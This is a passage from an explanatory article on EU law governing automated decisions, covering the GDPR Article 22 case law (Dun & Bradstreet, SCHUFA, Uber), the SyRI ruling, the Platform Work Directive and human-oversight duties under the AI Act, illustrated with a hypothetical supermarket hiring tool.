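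It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties did not mention this article. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the amendment also postponed the classification rules. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it applied yet. The exception for systems already in use may also exempt older tools from the article.

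### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading judgment on explanations arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

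A federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert said it should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also asked for the scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

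The Viennese court then put its questions to the Court of Justice, which took a different approach. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. If the score sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain the difference.

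The Court also ruled that an organisation cannot refuse simply by invoking a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the comparison scores the expert had asked for. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

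Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the assessment, and it was the phone operator that refused the contract. But the Court had already held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the federal court and the judgment in Luxembourg, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would spend that long in litigation over a phone contract, but others can now use the ruling without going through the same process.

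### What a good explanation can leave out

The judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the tool gives the applicant 79 points for her experience and qualifications and deducts points for a career gap at a rate of 3 per year. Her five-year gap leaves her with 64. If the recruiter reads only CVs with at least 78 points, the supermarket could tell her that the recruiter would have read hers if the gap had been four months or less.

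This would be useful because she would know what to contest. But suppose a diploma in retail management were worth another 15 points. The supermarket could say, just as truthfully, that she would have reached the recruiter with a diploma. That would sound like career advice and would not reveal that caring for a parent had counted against her. The Court's requirement that people understand which data the organisation used offers some protection, but an applicant may not grasp the importance of one item in a list of 30.

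Even the better explanation covers only her own application. To make a case of indirect discrimination, she would need to know how the tool treats women as a group, which is closer to what the Viennese expert wanted to disclose. An authority or a court can obtain such figures more easily than a rejected applicant.

### How secrecy helped to bring down SyRI

In the Netherlands, people defeated System Risk Indication (SyRI) without finding out how it worked. SyRI was a legal arrangement that let public bodies combine their data on residents, such as records of work, taxes, benefits and housing, to look for possible fraud. A risk model selected people who might deserve investigation. The state kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not have to tell people that it had analysed their data, or even that the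 system had produced a risk report on them.

A group of civil society organisations and two writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the interference with people's private lives. The government did not appeal.

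The claimants had not proved that SyRI discriminated, which would have been very hard while the model was secret. The court noted that the state had used the system in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias against poorer people and those with a migration background. The court counted the secrecy against the state because outsiders could not check whether the state had dealt with this risk. The organisations could also challenge the legislation as a whole, so no resident first had to discover that the system had flagged them.

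Secrecy can also count against a private employer. In *Meister*, decided in 2012, a rejected applicant suspected discrimination by a German company that would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider a refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. A supermarket that says nothing about its tool would therefore risk such a presumption.

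### Do explanations help people to spot errors?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the result. Across a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

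Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl studied a task closer to recruitment in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, using an AI system that highlighted the words that had influenced its suggestions. The highlighting did not help them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Participants overrode more of the suggestions that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words plainly revealed gender, but tended to leave stereotyped errors uncorrected when the words looked relevant to the job.

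A proxy such as a career gap is likely to look relevant to a recruiter. If she sees "five years out of work" highlighted, she may think the tool is using a sensible criterion. Both experiments used simplified tasks and tested people working with a system, so they provide little direct evidence about applicants, who know their own lives and have more reason to look for a mistake.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues did consider the perspective of the person affected. They presented 267 people with imaginary loan decisions and varied whether the decisions came with an explanation, a human overseer or a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to appeal made them consider the procedure fairer. They found no such effect from human oversight. But the study measured opinions about fairness,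 and an explanation doesn't serve people well if it leaves them satisfied with a wrong decision.

### Millions of reasons from online platforms

The Digital Services Act offers a much larger test. When a service removes a post or suspends an account, its statement of reasons must give the facts, the rule or law the service relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. All but small online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023.

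In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from two months of the database and found that platforms detected and decided most cases automatically. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X (formerly Twitter), and X reported using no automation. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X.

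Without the database, researchers could not have made these comparisons or noticed the contradictions. But platforms fill it in themselves, and it contains neither the removed posts nor the results of users' complaints. Researchers therefore cannot use it to tell whether an automated decision was wrong, or whether a human would have made a better one.

The individual statement is more useful because the user can act on it. Users of most platforms have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient reason to. It can usually restore a post. The supermarket could have a recruiter read the application ranked 212th again, but by then it may have hired someone else as store manager.

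## When does a person's involvement stop a decision from being automated?

Nobody opened 380 of the 400 CVs before the rejections went out. If the recruiter had glanced at them first, Article 22 of the GDPR might still have restricted those rejections. Courts and authorities have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### The restriction and its exceptions

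A solely automated decision falls under Article 22 only if its effects are legal or similarly significant. Cancelling someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. A song recommendation would have neither kind of effect.

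The Court of Justice has interpreted the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the wording, a "right not to be subject to" such a decision, suggests that people have to object first. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the prohibition with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

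*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a page by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions an organisation can rely on: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Consent would be a weak basis for the supermarket because it has to be freely given, and an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses. Authorisation by law suits public bodies better, for instance a tax office that issues simple assessments automatically.

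That leaves the contract exception, which also covers steps towards a contract. In joint guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to sift out irrelevant ones automatically. The supermarket has only 400 applications, and the recruiter could read the remaining 380 CVs in 19 hours at three minutes each. The chain would therefore struggle to show that automatic rejection was necessary.

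An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still offer safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

The applicant could use these rights to have someone read her CV, to explain that she spent the five years caring for a parent, and to argue that the gap doesn't affect whether she can run a store. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than the right to human intervention. A recruiter who reads the CV again and confirms the rejection has intervened, but may not have answered the applicant's argument.

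Many people could not use these rights because they have never heard of them. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could demand that a person step in (cited in PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

### What an organisation gains by adding a person

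If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, so the organisation does not need an exception or have to offer the three safeguards. The GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic involved largely does not apply either, because it is tied to automated decisions.

This gives the supermarket a reason to have the recruiter read all 400 CVs, with the tool's score beside each. If the recruiter reads them properly, the applicant at number 212 benefits, because a person considers her application before she is rejected rather than after she complains.

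But the supermarket would save time if the recruiter glanced at each CV for a few seconds and followed the score. If that were enough to take the decision outside Article 22, the applicant would lose the right to have a person review it, which she would have had if nobody had looked at her CV. She would still have other rights, such as access to her data and protection against discrimination, but neither would oblige the supermarket to reconsider her application.

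### The authorities' test

The 2018 guidelines were meant to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 through token human involvement. They require the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's results without influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as automated.

For the recruiter, authority means that she can invite the applicant ranked 212th without a regional manager having to approve every departure from the ranking. Competence means that she knows what a store manager does and roughly how reliable the tool's scores are. She must also look at the CV, because the score is only part of the relevant data. The authorities' test would probably give the following results.

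| What the recruiter does | Are the rejections solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Could stop the letters before midnight, but does not look at them | Yes |
| Approves 380 rejections with one click | Yes |
| Reads every CV but may not depart from the ranking | Yes |
| Reads every CV, weighs the score and can overrule it | No |

The second row shows why a human in the loop may not be enough. The recruiter's click puts her in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, but they treat what legally counts as a decision under Article 22 as a separate question. The first row is relevant to the AI Act, whose Article 14 will require that people can oversee high-risk systems. Having someone who could have intervened does not by itself take a decision out of Article 22.

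The Dutch authority has proposed going a little further. According to PPC Land, the draft it put out for consultation in March 2025 would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. This would make it harder for an organisation to rely on a job description that gives reviewers this power if they don't use it.

It is hard for an outsider to prove whether a review was meaningful. A job applicant, for example, cannot see how long the recruiter spent on her CV. The override rate, which is the share of outputs that staff change or reject, is one clue, and a rate of zero over thousands of cases would look suspicious. But even careful staff will rarely overrule a system that is nearly always right, and a higher rate might only mean that staff are changing results at random.

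### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Applying the authorities' test requires knowing which step is the decision. In many cases, one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA had given her a poor score.

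She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. It told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed its customers, and that they made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

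SCHUFA's argument would have left the loan applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender could say that one of its employees had made the decision, and it usually did not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA knew how it was calculated but said it had not made any decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument. The Wiesbaden court had found that too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

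A loan officer's signature does not help a credit-scoring agency argue that a human decided if the officer nearly always follows the score, because the agency already made the decision that matters when it produced the score. If the officer gives real weight to other things, such as the applicant's income and savings, the score may no longer be a decision in its own right. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may not be able to observe. The Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law validly authorised the scoring, but expressed serious doubts that it did.

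The same reasoning could apply to the hiring tool. Everyone ranked below 20th was rejected, so the ranking determined the outcome for 380 people even though a recruiter was involved in filling the job. If the software company calculates the scores on its own servers and sends them to the chain, the company's position could be like SCHUFA's. The chain is more clearly responsible for both the score and the rejection if it runs the tool itself.

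Authorities and courts have since acted against similar practices. According to PPC Land, the Austrian data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit indicators were unlawful under Article 22, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an official order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

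### The Uber and Ola drivers

SCHUFA concerned human involvement at the end of a process. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered cases in which people were involved partway through. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber and its Indian competitor Ola for information about how the companies used their data.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and a risk team in Kraków then examined the cases. According to Uber, two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted in 2021 that these were human decisions.

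The appeal court disagreed, holding that some of the deactivations were solely automated because the employees' part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. Having two people agree does not help if neither has a basis for disagreeing with the software. The ruling also shows that a company takes a risk if it cannot prove what its reviewers did, even if it has a written review procedure.

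The court also ordered both companies to explain other automated decisions, including those that allocated rides. Ola, for instance, used profiles of drivers' earnings and scores for the probability of fraud.

The Dutch data protection authority dealt with a more extreme case in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently for persistently low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Uber has since stopped the violations.

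The French authority, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because no human intervened at all. Nobody therefore had to assess the quality of a human review.

Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and the other years, and the authority has not published the total number of people affected.

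PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed. The drivers' complaint reached the French authority in 2020, so they will have waited a long time even if the fine stands.

### A stricter rule for platform work

For people who work through apps, the Platform Work Directive removes much of the incentive to add a token reviewer. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or a contract.

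The other rights in the directive still apply when a person is involved. A worker can demand an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

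The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. In the Kraków case, these rules would have made the employees' qualifications a legal requirement from the start.

Requiring a human to review a decision before it takes effect matters most where a mistake costs someone a day's income. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and may not carry over to Europe, but they suggest that review after a deactivation often comes too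 late.

The rule can delay urgent suspensions. A platform that detects what looks like a stolen account at three in the morning cannot suspend it until someone is available to make the decision. The directive also does not specify how thoroughly that person must consider a case, so a worker who suspects that an employee just clicked "confirm" would have to raise much the same arguments as the drivers in Amsterdam.

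Most workers cannot yet rely on these rules. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote them into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, citing the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status.

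Germany was among eight countries that had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Its upper house had asked the government for a bill on 25 September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech Republic had a draft, and Szabová expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

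The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them, but that does not help a courier in Berlin whose account closes tomorrow. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Germany passes a law, the courier must rely mainly on Article 22 and existing German law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

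### Complaints about removed posts

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement later in the process. A platform may remove a post automatically, and the volumes described earlier would make manual removal difficult. If the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff.

Most users do not complain, so their cases never reach a person. This may be acceptable when a filter mistakes a holiday photo for nudity, since the platform can restore the photo, but it is less acceptable when a shop loses its account in the week before Christmas. The closure might also fall under Article 22 if it affects the owner significantly enough.

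Requiring decisions to be taken "under the supervision of" staff is also weaker than the Platform Work Directive's rule that a human being must take the decision. A platform could have software draft the answers to complaints and trained staff check them. It could not leave everything to the software, but the law sets no minimum number of complaints that staff must read in full.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

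In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The draft would turn the article from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

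The argument for this second change is that a human could make almost any decision, given enough time. If that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply. An online lender could not approve a small loan in seconds, even if the customer preferred that to waiting for an employee. The argument against the change is that "necessary" would become a much weaker requirement. A company might call automation necessary when it is mainly cheaper, and people would then reach a human only if they knew to ask for one.

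EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, said in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would weaken Article 22, which it called one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. When the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure, EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The next compromise, in April 2026, brought back part of the Commission's idea. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the text kept the prohibition as a right, with limited exceptions. But a recital in the preamble stated that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals cannot override them.

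Supporters of reform disliked this way of legislating. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the operative text and expanding the recitals, which gave more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The complaint was about the omnibus in general, but it also applies to the April text on Article 22.

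The member states agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate the final text. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

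PPC Land suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under the Commission's version. That may be true, but Uber would still have had to show that suspending drivers automatically was necessary for its contracts with them. The supermarket would benefit more clearly, because it could argue that automatic sifting was necessary even though the recruiter could have read the remaining CVs in 19 hours. Under the April text, it would still have to let the applicant at number 212 ask for a person to read her CV.

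## What must a human overseer be able to do under the AI Act?

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, concerns what the hiring tool enables the recruiter to do, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what she did with the applications. Article 14 will apply to such tools from 2 December 2027, as will Article 26, which covers the staff and support the supermarket must provide.

Meeting these duties does not settle whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a rejection can still be solely automated even if the tool is well designed and the recruiter well informed. It would be if the recruiter relied on the ranking as heavily as lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores.

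### Why lawmakers wanted a person there

In the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The recruiter is therefore there largely to catch problems that the software company missed. This is a lot to ask of someone with 400 applications and a vacancy to fill, when the company had years of hiring records and still failed to notice how the tool affects people with career gaps.

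In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) reviewed the literature on how human oversight is supposed to make AI fairer and found three purposes: to correct bias, to have someone answerable, and to bring empathy into decisions.

Correcting bias is closest to the wording of Article 14, because protection from discrimination is a fundamental right. If the recruiter notices that everyone with a long career gap ranks below 200th, she can read those CVs herself.

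The argument about answerability is that a machine cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by the threat of having to pay, while people and organisations can pay and may be more careful because of that threat. In the hiring example, the supermarket would normally pay. But Corrêa and colleagues warn that the Act may put a disproportionate burden on the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

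Their example of empathy is a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a struggling student looks after siblings at home. The recruiter could make a similar allowance for the applicant at number 212, but only if the CV mentions the sick parent or somebody asks. Empathy can also conflict with equal treatment. If the recruiter moves up the three carers whose cover letters touch her, applicants with the same gap but drier letters keep the rank the tool gave them.

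The 2019 guidelines also linked oversight to human autonomy, but Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not state autonomy as a purpose of oversight. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake might want people to decide even when they decide worse than a machine. That position is harder to defend under Article 14, because the aim of oversight there is to reduce risk.

### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

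The software company must design the tool, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the tool's autonomy and the context in which it is used. The company can build measures into the tool where this is technically feasible, for example by holding back all rejection letters until midnight. It can also specify measures for the supermarket to carry out, such as having the recruiter read every CV with a career gap. It may do either or both, but it must identify the measures before putting the tool on the market.

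At that point the provider does not know how a particular customer works, such as whether a recruiter will have 20 hours for the applications or two. Corrêa and colleagues object that the Act treats the deployer as a "mere executor" of measures someone else has chosen, and that it does not require the provider and deployer to work together on oversight before the deployer starts using the system. The provider can learn from customers later, through its duty to monitor products it has sold.

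An inflexible design can even prevent a customer from improving its oversight. The supermarket might want the recruiter to form her own opinion of each CV before she sees the score, which Corrêa and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid over-reliance. She cannot do that if the tool always shows the CV and score together.

The company may also lack information about a language model inside its own tool. Punzi and colleagues warn that the deployer may then struggle to oversee it.

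### The five abilities

The tool must be supplied to the supermarket in a form that enables the recruiter to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". No authority has applied this list to a hiring tool yet, so the last column gives designs that would probably fail.

| The overseer must be able to | With the hiring tool | A design that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter sees that nobody with a career gap is in the top 100 | The tool shows one applicant at a time and no totals |
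| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | She remembers that a low score may put her off a good CV | The only warning is on page 60 of the manual |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 64 is a number of points, and what added to or reduced it | The tool displays "64", which she takes for a 64 percent chance of success |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves the applicant from number 212 to the interview list | The tool hides everyone ranked below 20th |
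| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She presses a button and no more letters go out | The button stops the ranking but not the letters already waiting to go |

The failure in the first row is easy to overlook because a bias against one group may show up only in the totals, as Amsterdam found, while a screen that shows one applicant at a time may look like careful, individual treatment. A recruiter who is supposed to detect anomalies therefore needs figures for groups as well as individual files.

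The recruiter overrides the tool when she disagrees with it about one applicant, and stops it when she no longer trusts it at all. When she stops it, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". That is fairly easy to picture for an industrial robot. For a hiring tool, it presumably means that applicants the tool has not yet ranked wait for a person to review them, rather than being rejected automatically.

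The drafters assumed that overseers who understand a system will act on what they understand. Corrêa and colleagues object that explanations can increase people's trust in a malfunctioning system, and that people often perform badly when they have to take over from a machine in an unexpected situation. The list fits AI agents even less well because they are meant to work largely without people, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

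All five items describe what the recruiter must be able to do, but Article 14 does not require her to override anything or to open a minimum number of CVs. The software company may have fully complied even if she understands the tool, has all the controls she needs and still lets all 380 rejections go out unread.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider's oversight measures must ensure this.

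Suppose a football club lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans, and the system matches a man at the gate to someone on the list. The club cannot turn him away on one steward's confirmation alone. If two stewards each miss one false match in ten, independently of each other, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if the second steward trusts the first, or a bad photograph leads both to the same mistake, the figure stays close to one in ten. The word "separately" therefore matters. Uber also required its two reviewers in Kraków to agree, but that did not satisfy the Amsterdam court.

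The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could help when police are looking for a missing child and only one officer is on duty. But in these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

Even where the exception applies, Article 26 forbids police who use biometric identification on recorded footage from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

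None of this applies to the hiring tool, for which one overseer is enough.

### What the supermarket has to add

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In hiring, for example, an intern who has never hired anyone would lack the competence, and a recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the system's ranking of candidates would lack the authority.

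The supermarket must also use the tool according to its instructions and monitor how it works. If it has reason to believe that even correct use may endanger people's rights, it must promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the tool. The recruiter's discovery about career gaps could give it such a reason, if she reports it and someone at head office takes her seriously. The supermarket must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so an applicant who complains soon enough may find a record of what happened.

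These duties look weaker than those in the Platform Work Directive, because Article 26 neither requires enough overseers nor protects them from dismissal for overriding a decision. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures.

Corrêa and colleagues particularly regret that the Act does not guarantee overseers enough time. If the supermarket gave the recruiter two hours for all 400 applications, she would have 18 seconds for each. An applicant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes time, but the supermarket could reply that lawmakers would have mentioned time if they had meant to include it. A fixed number of minutes would make little sense in a law that covers both hiring tools and systems for power grids. Corrêa and colleagues instead propose requiring that overseers have sufficient time given the system's features.

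They also recall that the Court of Justice has asked for more. In a case about airline passenger data, it required member states to give the staff who review automated matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". The AI Act does not expressly require the supermarket to write such rules for its recruiter. Writing them would still be sensible, because otherwise she has to work out for herself when a career gap justifies overriding a score.

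Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. *AI literacy*, a page by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator, quotes the Act's definition of the term as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) recounts that providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff.

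The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden especially for smaller companies. The Commission and the member states must help, for instance by offering training and practical examples.

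For the recruiter, the change matters mainly until December 2027. After that, Article 26 will require her to have the necessary training, regardless of Article 4. Until then, the supermarket could probably meet its duty under the AI Act with a suitable short course, even if she still could not interpret a score afterwards. For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4 will remain the Act's only general rule on what the people using them should know.

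### Systems that only assist

Some systems are not classed as high-risk even though their use is on the Act's list. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, shown here with examples from hiring.

| The system is intended to | Possible example |
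|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications |
| Improve the result of something a person has already done | Polishing a rejection letter the recruiter has written |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging that the recruiter has become stricter since last year |
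| Prepare for an assessment | Translating CVs |

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as the supermarket's ranking tool. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that advertises its product for recruitment also cannot avoid high-risk classification by stating in its terms of service that the product is not for that use. The Commission should have issued the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, dates the draft to 19 May.

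A system can remain high-risk under the AI Act even when a person is in charge of it. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. The AI Act's stricter approach makes sense, because its oversight duties would achieve little if having an overseer were enough to avoid them.

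The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, and no authority has to approve that assessment before the system goes on sale. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this arrangement, particularly in the third condition. For example, a program might compare a teacher's marks with those she gave in earlier years and flag any that look too generous. It is supposed to leave her assessment alone until she has properly reviewed the flag, but it influences grades if she lowers every flagged mark because she assumes the program is right. The duty to make her aware of this tendency, known as automation bias, applies only to high-risk systems,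 so the program's developer would not have to warn her. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

The rule on profiling narrows the gap in hiring, since most tools that evaluate applicants will profile them. The gap is wider for programs that examine documents or a person's past decisions, although some of those may also involve profiling.

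### Can anyone prove a lack of awareness?

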